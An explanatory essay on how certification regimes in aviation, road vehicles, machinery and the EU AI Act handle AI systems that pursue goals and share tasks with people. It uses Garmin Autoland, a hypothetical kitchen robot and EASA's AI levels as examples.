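# Certifying AI systems that act on goals and share tasks with people

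## What a certificate approves, and how pursuing a goal differs from following a script

Certification is a formal finding by an authority or accredited body that a product, person or organisation meets stated requirements. Airliners need it before they carry passengers, car models before they go on sale, and pilots before they fly for hire. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) trace the practice to the craft guilds of twelfth-century Europe, where membership was proof of professional skill. Certification was extended to machines later, once they had begun to take over parts of the work.

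The rules for machines and the rules for people have since diverged. An authority that approves a machine examines a design in which the makers have already decided how the machine will work. An authority that licenses a pilot or a doctor relies on that person's judgement to handle cases no one foresaw. Some AI systems are now given a goal and work out their own way of reaching it, which requires something like judgement. Existing procedures have no obvious place for such machines.

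### Who produces what

Most of the work in a certification falls to the applicant, usually the manufacturer. Aviation has the most formal process, which in Europe is run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides it into four steps. The applicant presents a design, and EASA fixes the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. The applicant then proposes a programme that names a means of showing compliance with each rule, such as an analysis, a simulation, a ground test or a flight test. Once EASA has accepted the programme, the applicant carries it out, and EASA's experts examine the results, more closely where they see more risk. If the results satisfy them, EASA issues a type certificate. According to EASA's *From idea to the sky*, this usually takes five to seven years for a large aircraft. American law also makes the applicant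 responsible for showing compliance. Under section 21.20 of the federal aviation regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the applicant must show that it has met every applicable requirement and supply a statement certifying that it has complied.

Certification can accommodate new kinds of design, but it can take a lot of work. When Airbus built an extra fuel tank into the fuselage of its A321XLR, the existing specifications for large aeroplanes did not fully cover it, so EASA wrote special conditions on crash safety, fire and the protection of occupants. By EASA's count, the project took over 400 technical meetings, 900 hours of test flying and more than 500 certification documents. It helped a good deal that engineers could say beforehand what might go wrong with a fuel tank under a passenger cabin.

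Standards bodies supply the accepted methods. Fisher and colleagues use "standard" to mean a document, usually from a panel of experts, that guides applicants in proving they comply with an authority's rules. The American organisation RTCA publishes DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, and meeting its objectives is the main way to get software approved for civil aircraft.

The fourth party is the independent assessor, who matters most where no authority examines the product before sale. Many goods in Europe, from machinery to medical devices, carry the CE marking, and the European Union's *CE marking* states that no central EU body grants it. The manufacturer assesses the product, assembles the technical documentation and affixes the mark, and national authorities may check afterwards. For some products, the law also requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess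 the product and certify its conformity. Aviation authorities also use outsiders. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addresses its order on type certification, in the FAA (2017) version, to both its own staff and persons and organisations it has designated.

Certification produces a legal finding rather than a scientific one, as Fisher and colleagues point out. The authority has found that the evidence meets the rules, but this doesn't show whether the rules require the right evidence.

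### Equipment, people and operations

A single airline flight depends on several certificates. The type certificate covers the aircraft's design. GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, a textbook chapter, explains that permission to operate an aircraft must come from a separate airworthiness certificate. A production certificate covers the factory's ability to keep building to the approved design. These three certificates concern equipment. The pilots hold personal certificates, commonly called licences. The airline holds an operating certificate, and the company that designed the aircraft may also need approval as an organisation. The American statute that govinfo publishes lists airman, type, production, airworthiness and air carrier operating certificates as separate certificates that the FAA may issue.

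Other sectors similarly approve equipment, people and organisations separately. For road vehicles, the European Union (2024) defines type-approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant provisions. The driver needs a licence, and a coach company needs permission to run coaches. In a hospital, the infusion pump carries a CE marking, the doctor has a licence, and the hospital has its own regulator.

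Each approval depends on the others. The authority approves a cockpit assuming that a trained pilot will operate it, and examines the pilot assuming that the cockpit will behave as the manual describes. Moving a task from the pilot to the cockpit therefore affects both approvals, even if the task stays the same.

An authority decides how much evidence it wants about a piece of equipment from its assurance level, a grade based on how severe a failure would be. According to *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*, a catastrophic failure in a large aeroplane must be extremely improbable, about one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Engineers can estimate such rates for pumps and relays from their failure histories. Software does not wear out, and nobody can work out a comparable figure for it, so DO-178C grades it from Level A, where an error could contribute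 to a catastrophe, down to Level E, where an error would not affect safety. Higher grades require the developer to document more reviews, tests and independent checks. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, has similar grades called safety integrity levels, and Fisher and colleagues note that it recommends formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of software) at all but the lowest. Because the grade depends on the consequences of failure and not on how the software produces its outputs, a lookup table and an elaborate planner that could each crash the same aircraft would get the same level.

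### Landing by script

Garmin Autoland is a useful case because it appears to exercise judgement. It is an emergency function for small aircraft that can pick an airport, fly there, land and stop with no pilot at the controls. AVweb's *First Autoland-Equipped Aircraft FAA Certified* reported that the Piper M600/SLS was the first aircraft to receive FAA type certification with it. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, dates the initial certification to May 2020. Authorities approve Autoland one aircraft type at a time. Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, reported one of the latest approvals in September 2026.

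Autoland can start in three ways, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. Someone on board can press a button, the system can detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and check for a response from the pilot without getting one, or it can make an emergency descent first and then check for a response. It then chooses an airport. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, lists the candidates as suitable airports within 200 nautical miles, plus the destination in the flight plan, each with a published satellite-guided approach. The list excludes airports in Class B airspace, the category for the busiest American airports. The software weights fuel, runway length, weather, terrain and the presence of a control tower, then ranks the candidates and picks the best in under a second. Garmin's test pilots vetted the weights, according to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin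 Autoland*.

The rest of Autoland's behavior is just as fixed in advance. It broadcasts set messages, filling in the aircraft's registration, position and runway. If rain at the chosen airport passes a set limit, it picks another airport. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on until the signal returns. The FAA notice, which covers the three aircraft types certified in 2020, also lists what Autoland does not do. It does not check notices of closed runways, see and avoid other traffic, or change its route when a controller tells it to.

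Garmin's engineers could not have listed every flight on which this might happen, but they fixed the criteria, the weights and the available actions, and an assessor can go through all of them before approval. The system is scripted because its designers have set every step and every branching condition in advance.

The first real use of Garmin's Emergency Autoland showed a limit of following a script. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, the system engaged automatically, and they chose to leave it on and monitor it, ready to take over. It selected an airport near Denver and landed there safely. On the way, it broadcast "pilot incapacitation"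 over the radio, which was untrue. The message is part of the script, which has no branch for healthy pilots who choose to leave the system on. No harm from the error has been reported, and an assessor could have found it years earlier by reading the list of messages.

A goal-directed system receives an outcome to reach and selects the steps itself. Suppose the same aircraft carried one, with access to the same controls, radio and databases, and its only instruction was to get everyone on board to safety. It would first have to settle what the instruction means. A passenger who is having a stroke may be safer landing beside a hospital forty minutes away than at the nearest runway. "Everyone on board" also leaves out the people under the flight path, who presumably count as well. The system would then have to choose how to reach safety, and it might use the big airport that Autoland always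 avoids, cross restricted airspace, or land in a field. Over Colorado, it would have had to judge whether the two pilots in masks were fit to fly or only believed they were, because lack of oxygen can leave people both confused and confident.

A system that pursues a goal could do better than Autoland. If a controller told it that the runway was closed, it could go elsewhere. But in its first real emergency, it might also do something that no engineer, test pilot or official had considered.

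This difference seems to be one of degree. Autoland also has a goal, if landing safely is a goal, and it chooses between means. Fisher and colleagues similarly note that one could say a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a fixed temperature, but that its behaviour is so simple that the description adds nothing. There are plenty of cases in between. A route planner follows a formula that its designers wrote, yet it may produce a route that none of them would have drawn. The difference still matters for certification, where the practical question is how much of the choice is still open on the day of approval. With Autoland the open part is which runway comes top of a ranking that pilots have already vetted, while with the imagined system it includes what counts as success.

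### Three properties that "autonomous" runs together

Both systems would pass for autonomous in ordinary speech, and the word is a poor guide to what needs certifying. Fisher and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision, which already joins two properties. Popular usage tends to throw in a third, that the system has learned its behaviour from data. The three vary independently:

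| Origin of behaviour | Choice of steps | Human oversight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed | Scripted | Supervised | An airliner's automatic landing, with two pilots watching |
| Programmed | Scripted | Unsupervised | Autoland with an unconscious pilot |
| Learned | Scripted | Supervised | A neural network that only recognises runways and marks them on the pilot's display |
| Learned | Scripted | Unsupervised | The same network feeding a fixed landing sequence on a cargo drone that nobody is watching |
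| Programmed | Goal-directed | Supervised | A hand-written planner that builds its own emergency plan from a list of possible actions, then waits for the pilot to accept it |
| Programmed | Goal-directed | Unsupervised | The same planner on a drone out of radio contact |
| Learned | Goal-directed | Supervised | A language-model agent that rebooks stranded passengers, with a clerk approving each purchase |
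| Learned | Goal-directed | Unsupervised | The same agent buying tickets overnight on its own |

Learning and pursuing goals cause different problems for an assessor. Learning affects what kind of proof is available. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series, suggests that it might be possible to verify an autonomous system's control module formally, but that any verification of perception by neural networks would have to be statistical. The runway recogniser has only this problem, because its task is narrow and easy to state. The hand-written planner pursues goals without learning, and an engineer can explain every line of its code but still not know what plan it will produce in a situation nobody has tried. Software agents built on language models usually combine learning with goals, which is probably why people often treat the two as the same.

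How closely people supervise a system depends on the situation as well as the software. Garmin designed Autoland for use when no one in the cockpit can fly, but over Colorado it ran with two pilots monitoring it. Adding a supervisor does not always make a system safer. Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a system and its operator can itself cause dangerous failures. Many official scales of autonomy, including EASA's AI levels, mainly grade how a person and a machine share work and authority, so a system's place on the scale may be a poor guide to whether it learned its behaviour or pursues goals.

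### Equipment that does a licensed person's work

The King Air's operator told AIN that the pilots had left Autoland engaged under their emergency command authority, and cited the American rule that makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. The flight therefore involved two kinds of approval, because Autoland was approved as equipment to descend, rank airports and land, while the pilots were licensed to decide whether to let it. If the pilots had been unconscious, Autoland would have followed the same script, and its designers and the authorities would have made the relevant choices years earlier.

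A goal-directed system would make such choices during the flight. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) separates the ability to make a decision from the right to make it, and a type certificate is mostly evidence of ability. Regulators have been slow to address the right to decide. *Trust and Safety* (2021) reported that nobody in Australia could release an autonomous aircraft without the aviation regulator's approval, but that the regulations had no provisions specific to autonomous aircraft systems. Some researchers propose licensing such systems roughly as people are licensed. Topcu and colleagues expected human operators to still need licences, and found it unclear how anyone could set the specifications for certifying an autonomous system.

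The specifications are hard to write because so much of a pilot's work has never been written down. Fisher and colleagues observe that the requirements for conventional systems assume a trained operator will behave professionally, without spelling out what that involves. No rule tells a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, but a pilot who lost one would notice and stop trying manoeuvres that need two. Software must have that ability built in, along with everything else that examiners take for granted in a person. For now, a goal-directed system would have to go through the process for equipment. That process begins with a list of requirements, and nobody has a complete list for the pilot's share of the work.

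## Stating what the system is for: functions, tasks and intended purpose

An applicant begins by stating what the product does, because the requirements depend on it. For example, an infusion pump delivers a drug at a set rate, and wheel brakes slow an aircraft on the ground. Engineers call such a statement a function, and much of the later work depends on it. They set the assurance level by asking what would happen if the function failed, and they test whether the product performs the function in the conditions it is likely to encounter.

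For a scripted system, the function is a short description of the script. The function of a goal-directed system is harder to state. The applicant can give the goal in one sentence, but that covers a vast range of behaviour. The alternative is to try to list every task the system might set itself, but it may be impossible to know those tasks until the system has set them. Rules for road vehicles, machinery, AI software and aviation handle this problem differently, and all are incomplete.

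### Driving, but not where to

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules include a UN Regulation under which national authorities will approve types of vehicle. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned of the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

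The central function in these rules is the dynamic driving task. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rule-making, gives the definition as the "real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which aligned several definitions in the EU's rules for automated vehicles with the UN work, describes operational functions as small corrections to steering, braking and acceleration, along with immediate reactions to avoid a crash. Tactical functions include deciding whether to overtake, when to change lanes and how fast to go. BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT) (updated)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, puts operational functions on a scale of milliseconds and tactical ones on a scale of seconds.

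A slower, strategic level sits above these and includes choosing the destination. The UN definition omits it. BSI expressly excludes strategic functions, as does FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), part of a European vocabulary for automated transport. FAME's entry names trip scheduling and the selection of destinations and waypoints. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer's safety case must cover the entire driving task, but presumably it need not cover the reason for the journey.

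European approvals narrow the function further by tying it to a type of use. The uses in the rules on EUR-Lex include carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a predefined route with fixed start and end points, and automated valet parking. In the official parking tests, each trip begins with a request, and the car drives between a handover point and a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The car plans its own path but does not initiate the trip.

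This boundary works well when the passenger gives an address, which leaves little to interpret, but badly when the passenger gives an aim. If someone told a car to take their father somewhere he can get help, the car would have to choose between a pharmacy, a clinic and a hospital with a stroke unit. It could drive perfectly to the wrong one. That error might kill him, and it would lie outside the function the authority had approved. Authorities did certify Garmin Autoland's choice of airport, but Garmin had fixed the ranking criteria in advance.

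### A defined task and a list of hazards

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It has a rule for control systems that work with some autonomy and have wholly or partly self-evolving behaviour or logic. Manufacturers must design these systems so that the machine takes no action beyond its "defined task and movement space" and can be corrected at any time to keep it safe. The wording is unclear about whether software that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

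The regulation also determines when a manufacturer needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. Its first annex lists the riskier categories of machinery in two parts. Article 25(2) requires a notified body to take part in assessing machinery in the first part, which includes systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Article 25(3) allows manufacturers to assess machinery in the second part themselves if they apply harmonised standards (European standards with official recognition) that cover all the relevant safety requirements.

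The movement space is fairly easy to check, because an engineer can mark it on a floor plan and fit the machine with stops. A defined task is a written description, and it matters because of how engineers assess risk under ISO 12100, the general international standard for the safety of machinery. They first set the machine's limits, which include its intended use, its reasonably foreseeable misuse, the space it needs and its working life. They then look for hazards in every phase from installation to scrapping, which requires knowing what operations the machine performs and what tasks people carry out around it. For each hazard, they estimate how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. If the risk is too high, they reduce it by changing the design if they can, then by adding guards, and finally by warning the user.

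Engineers derive the list of hazards from the list of tasks. For example, the blade of a bread slicer is dangerous to someone who reaches past it to clear the crumbs, and an engineer who has not thought of that task may fit the guard in the wrong place. If a machine invents tasks, the task list will have gaps, and so will the hazard list. The engineer can still write down general hazards such as crushing and burning, but cannot easily estimate how often a person will be near the machine during an unlisted task.

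### Purpose as the supplier describes it

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and sorts systems by intended purpose, which it defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider" (roughly, the supplier). The provider's instructions, advertising, statements and technical documents are the evidence for the intended purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside it.

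A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act, and so subject to heavy duties, in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, for which EU law requires third-party assessment. Or its purpose can fall under one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or credit. Classifying systems by use is awkward for an assistant that will attempt almost any task.

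Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, thinks this changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants.

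Law firms differ somewhat in how they read the position. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that because the user decides what to do with a general assistant, the user defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations. It finds that the draft guidelines largely confirm this, but concedes that the passage on broad marketing creates something like a presumption against providers. Wilson Sonsini (2026) focuses on the provider's wording and advises companies to write their promotional material, contracts and instructions with care.

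Wilson Sonsini's emphasis seems closer to the Act, whose definition refers to the provider's intention. DLA Piper's reading fits better in the narrower case where a provider has clearly excluded recruitment and a company uses the assistant to rank job applicants anyway. The company may then have changed the purpose and legally become the provider.

The draft also makes it harder to avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. Wilson Sonsini reports that where several AI systems contribute to a decision, they count as one system for classification, and gives the example of AI agents that supply data to a decision-making system. DLA Piper similarly warns that splitting functions between tools does not avoid high-risk status. This is difficult to apply in practice to a goal-directed system, because it may call on other software that its provider has never heard of, and the combination that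 needs classifying may exist for only a few minutes.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) forecast that the Commission would adopt a final version by the end of 2026, and the text appears to have still been a draft in early December. Companies now have longer to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated, gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

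### Aviation's limit to narrow AI

EASA's draft guidance on AI covers only artificial narrow intelligence, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that quotes the draft. Artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The draft is the third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, which gives guidance to applicants and is a step towards binding rules. EASA (2026) opened a consultation on it in June 2026. The new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

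According to the same post, large language models are nevertheless in scope, with strict limits on how critical their role may be. The exclusion therefore seems to concern the system's job more than the type of model. An applicant could propose a general-purpose model that only summarises weather reports for the crew. It is less clear how EASA would treat a system whose specific job was to manage the flight, since that is nominally a single function but includes most of what a captain does.

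EASA describes the joint work of people and machines in three layers. A goal is the purpose of the work, a high-level task is a cluster of tasks that serves the goal, and a task is one discrete, complete activity. For example, getting the passengers safely to Denver would be a goal, handling a diversion would be a high-level task, and looking up a runway's length would be a task. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors in September 2026, EASA suggested that authorities ask what high-level task a system is meant to support, what decisions it may influence, what it should not be used for, and what the limits are of its operating domain (the declared conditions in which it is designed to work). An authority that knows a scripted system's high-level task can get the individual tasks from the design, but a goal-directed system determines them during the flight.

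### "Tidy the kitchen"

Imagine a company that sells a wheeled household robot with two arms. An owner tells it to tidy the kitchen and goes out. The instruction could imply at least the following:

| Task | What the robot has to decide | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Load the dishwasher | Which items can stand the heat | A glass shatters and the shards stay on the floor |
| Put away the knives | Where knives belong | A toddler can open the drawer |
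| Put away the food | What is still fit to eat | Someone eats spoiled chicken |
| Wipe the worktops | Which cleaning products to use | Bleach and an acid descaler give off chlorine gas |
| Take out the rubbish | What counts as rubbish | A hearing aid wrapped in a tissue goes into the bin |
| Clear away small objects | Whether to move the medicines | A patient misses a dose |
| Deal with a pan on the hob | Whether someone is cooking | The robot ruins dinner, or leaves the gas on |
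| Get the dog out of the way | How to move an unwilling animal | The dog bites, or runs into the road |

Some owners would say the last two tasks are not part of tidying, but others would be furious to come home and find the kitchen neat with the gas still on.

The driving and aviation rules do not apply to kitchens, but their definitions can still be tried there. An approval modelled on the driving task would cover how the robot moves, including operational tasks such as adjusting its grip on a wet plate and tactical ones such as waiting for a child to pass. It would not cover strategic decisions about what to pick up and where to put it. In a car, someone else usually makes the strategic decision by supplying an address. In the kitchen, strategic decisions take up most of the middle column of the table and cause most of the harm, since the robot could throw away the hearing aid even if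 it moved well.

Whether the Machinery Regulation applies depends partly on the customer. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules cover, so it might not apply to the home version of the robot but would apply to the same robot sold to a café. In the café, the movement space is the kitchen floor and whatever the arms can reach, perhaps excluding the hob. The defined task is harder to specify, because "tidying" would cover almost anything the robot does, while a list would mean the robot must leave alone whatever is not on it.

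The outside assessor might also examine the wrong part of the system. If learned, self-evolving software stops the arms when a person comes near, the software performs a safety function and a notified body must examine it. If a conventional sensor stops the arms and the learned software only decides what to tidy, the software may not need that examination, although its decisions cause most of the hazards in the table.

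Under the AI Act, tidying is not a listed high-risk use, so the product route matters more. The draft's chapter on products shows that convenience software can be a safety component. The European Commission's example is AI that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency, which qualifies if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A planner that might leave the gas on looks similar. But the product must also need third-party assessment. In the draft, the Commission treats machinery on either part of the machinery regulation's list as meeting this condition, even if the maker may assess the product itself by following harmonised standards. A café robot on that list would therefore be high-risk. Makers of radio equipment, however, can assess safety themselves without a notified body or harmonised standards, so the home robot could well avoid high-risk status even with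 the same planner and gas hob.

Advertising could change the result. If the company says its robot will help with anything around the house, an owner might foreseeably ask it to report on how well a paid cleaner works. That resembles evaluating workers, which is one of the Act's listed uses. Under the draft's wording, the robot might then be high-risk because it could report on the cleaner's work, and its handling of knives and bleach would not have affected the classification.

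EASA's questions are more useful because they cover exclusions as well as purpose. The robot's supplier could reasonably give "clear up after a meal" as the high-level task, declare a domain of well-lit kitchens with dry floors and no small children present, and rule out medicines, animals and the hob. But the supplier would be guessing what owners will ask for and how the robot will interpret it. An owner's instruction to "tidy the kitchen" contains none of the exclusions, so they have to come from somewhere else.

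### Declaring less

The supplier's obvious remedy is to claim less, for example by selling the robot only for moving dishes from the table to the dishwasher. An engineer can then list the hazards, test the robot with a few hundred kinds of crockery and say what would count as going beyond the task. This claim is also honest, while "household assistant" may not be, because the company has some evidence that the robot can move dishes but probably very little about tasks involving the dog.

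The supplier has to keep to the same narrow purpose in everything it says about the robot. Under the Commission's draft, an advertisement that shows the robot also sorting the post could undermine a carefully worded instruction manual, at least if the extra use is high-risk. ISO 12100 also requires the manufacturer to plan for foreseeable misuse, whatever the label says. Buyers will ask a robot with two good arms to pick up toys, for example. The AI Act's classification is less strict on this point, because misuse is not part of the intended purpose. A supplier could therefore have a convincing narrow purpose on paper and a robot that obeys every other request. The stated purpose describes the product only if the robot refuses requests outside it, such as picking up toys.

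A robot that declines to deal with the toys is less useful to its owner, who bought it partly to avoid spelling out each job. Limiting its tasks can also make it less safe in an emergency. A robot that handles only dishes will load plates beside a smouldering tea towel, where a more general one might have moved the towel or called for help. Garmin accepted a similar loss when it kept Autoland away from the busiest airports, but Autoland has one very important job, while much of a household robot's appeal is in the many small jobs it can do.

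An intermediate design would give the robot a list of objects it may move, a shorter list of things it must never touch, and an instruction to leave everything else where it is and ask. Dishes, food packaging and obvious rubbish probably make up most of the mess in most kitchens, so this robot might keep much of its usefulness. For a first approval, that seems better than either a dishwasher-loading machine or an unrestricted assistant. The design still depends on the robot recognising objects, because a rule against touching medicines won't protect tablets in an unmarked saucer if the robot doesn't know what they are. An owner who gets twenty questions during a meeting may also start saying yes to all of them.

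## Dividing tasks between people and the system

A kitchen robot that stops to ask its owner about tablets in an unmarked saucer is sharing a job, because it does the carrying but leaves the decision to the owner. Pilots share work with their equipment in a similar way, but the split may change several times in one flight. Before approving the equipment, an authority has to know which tasks the equipment will do and how the pilot can take them back.

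*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024, gives a detailed method for describing how tasks are split between people and the system. The proposed third issue extends the method to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from an explicit store of knowledge), and EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026. The second issue probably matters more for now, because EASA is basing its rulemaking on it, according to the terms of reference for that work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

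### From goals to tasks

Under the second issue, an applicant does the following:

1. List the people who will use the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training.
2. For each of them, name the goals and high-level tasks they will pursue with the system.
3. Decide where the system begins and ends.
4. Write a concept of operations, which divides the high-level tasks into tasks, gives each one to a person or the system, describes scenarios (including ones where the system performs badly) and sets the operating domain.
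5. Record how users' views affected the design.
6. Break the system down into functions and assign them to its parts.
7. Classify the system by AI level.

In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, Werner (2025) tries the method on an airborne collision-avoidance system and defines its task allocation as part of the concept of operations.

In EASA's example, a pilot and an AI system share the goal "manage flight profile". One high-level task under that goal is to descend the aircraft. The system controls speed, with the throttle and airbrakes for example, while the pilot controls attitude (the angle of the aircraft) and trim.

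A task can pass from the pilot to the system and back, but they may never both hold it at once. If both controlled the throttle and had different target speeds, they would move it back and forth. This is also why EASA wants every task to be discrete and complete. If the system's task were to "help with speed", nobody could tell who controlled the throttle. The rule doesn't expressly exclude a task that neither holds, and that may be worse. A pilot who believes the system is controlling the speed, when it has disconnected, may not look at the airspeed until it is too low.

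A goal-directed system first causes problems at step four. EASA describes a scenario, in a given context, as "a sequence of actions in response to a triggering event" that aims to fulfil a task. The applicant can supply the context and the trigger for such a system, but has to either guess the sequence or run the system many times and report what it tended to do.

The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that may go to either the person or the system, and the allocation pattern is who holds each task at a given moment. EASA illustrates both with a system that manages altitude. Its scheme might include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending the flaps, setting the thrust, and setting a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot. In cruise, the system may only monitor and manage speed to stay level. In the initial climb, it may control the flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude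 and speed. Only the pattern differs between these two phases. In the flight-profile example, the throttle could also pass to the pilot for the last part of the descent without changing the scheme.

A fixed scheme protects against a system that interprets its goal in an unexpected way. If the scheme contains only flight controls, the system can't broadcast a false message about the pilots, whatever it infers about them.

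### The levels

EASA built its levels on a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying out the action. EASA combines these functions with authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The second issue has Levels 1A to 3B but gives guidance only up to 2B. Level 0 appears in the paper EASA prepared for the aviation directors' conference in September 2026. The examples below are illustrations, and all but one involve an aircraft that has to divert.

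| Level | How the work is divided | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Does not arise | Software sorts recorded engine data in the background |
| 1A | The system adds to what the person sees or understands | Full | A display marks the runways within range |
| 1B | The system helps the person choose | Full | A display suggests three airports and the pilot picks one |
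| 2A | The system acts, and may decide, while the person can check every decision and step in | Full | The pilot picks an airport and the system flies the approach |
| 2B | The system and the person share a goal and exchange tasks as they go | Partial | A virtual co-pilot takes over the radio while the pilot deals with smoke |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person can overrule it when alerted | Limited | A cargo aircraft diverts itself, and a remote operator can order another airport after an alert |
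| 3B | The system decides and acts with nobody involved | None | The same aircraft diverts with no operator |

The difference between EASA's levels 2A and 2B matters most for dividing tasks. At 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the system helps the person reach the person's own goal, and tasks are divided in a predefined pattern. Presumably the pattern can still differ between climb and cruise, if the designers set both patterns and the switch between them in advance. At 2B, called collaboration, the person and the system work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks in real time, so they need to communicate, which 2A hardly requires.

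At Level 3 the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions. According to mefby, the draft third issue allows either a remote person or an independent oversight system to do the monitoring. This authority also raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome, which EASA considers unaffected up to Level 2.

EASA adds rules to stop applicants from choosing a convenient level. A system gets the highest level that any of its capabilities reaches, and an applicant in doubt must assume the higher one. The level also does not change during operation. If a drone flies under close supervision for most of its route but can finish the trip alone when it loses radio contact, it has the higher level all the time. EASA contrasts this with ordinary automation scales, on which a system can move up and down as it operates.

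EASA warns applicants against splitting a system into small functions before classifying it. An automatic throttle, for example, makes many small corrections that no pilot approves, and each might look like unsupervised automation on its own. Applicants should instead classify the work at the highest level at which the person and the system interact.

Under the second issue, only systems that contain machine learning get a level. Garmin Autoland would get none because it works by hand-written rules, even though it can land an aircraft with nobody in control. A hand-written planner that invents its own emergency plans would also get none, though the third issue's extension to symbolic AI may change that. As mefby explains it, the draft distinguishes conventional programs, in which people wrote every rule, from software that draws its own inferences from a knowledge base. The planner could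 well count as inference software, but Autoland would not.

### Why changing patterns are hard to certify

The difficulty with Level 2B is the number of ways to divide tasks between the pilot and the system. If either can hold each of *n* tasks, there are 2ⁿ possible divisions. A descent with five such tasks (throttle, airbrakes, attitude, trim and flaps) has 2⁵ = 32.

An assessor also has to consider switches between patterns. A switch can start from any of the 32 patterns and end in any of the other 31, so there are 32 × 31 = 992 possible switches. In general, n tasks give 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1) switches. Ten tasks give 1,024 patterns and 1,047,552 switches, about a thousand times as many switches as five tasks.

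Switching between two safe patterns can itself be unsafe, so switches need separate attention. For example, a pilot might slow the aircraft, extend the flaps, and then hand the speed tasks to the system, which still has a target of 280 knots from earlier in the descent. The system would then open the throttle and exceed the maximum safe speed for the flaps. Either the pilot or the system could have safely controlled the throttle throughout.

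No one would actually test all 992 switches. Ten checks, one for each task with each holder, would be enough if the five tasks were wholly independent. But more thrust tends to pitch many aircraft up, and extending the flaps changes the trim, so the number needed is somewhere between ten and 992. If the pilot and the system exchange only one task at a time, each pattern leads to five others, which gives 160 switches. But a switch that is safe in cruise may be dangerous just above the runway, and counting four phases of flight separately would raise the total from 992 to 3,968. The calculation also assumes that every task always has a holder. Allowing for tasks that nobody holds raises the number of patterns from 32 to 243.

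Designers can cut the numbers in two ways. They can take tasks out of the scheme. If the pilot always keeps trim and flaps, three tasks remain, with 8 patterns and 56 switches. Or they can keep all five tasks and permit only a few patterns, usually called modes:

| Mode | Throttle | Airbrakes | Attitude | Trim | Flaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Speed control | System | System | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
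| Full descent | System | System | System | System | System |

A system with three modes has six possible switches between them. If the designers forbid a direct jump from manual to full descent, five remain, and a team could test them all in every phase of flight, in good weather and bad. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) takes a similar approach to systems that people and machines control together. It treats each level of automation as a separate design variant, defined by the actions available to the automation, so that engineers can compare the variants systematically.

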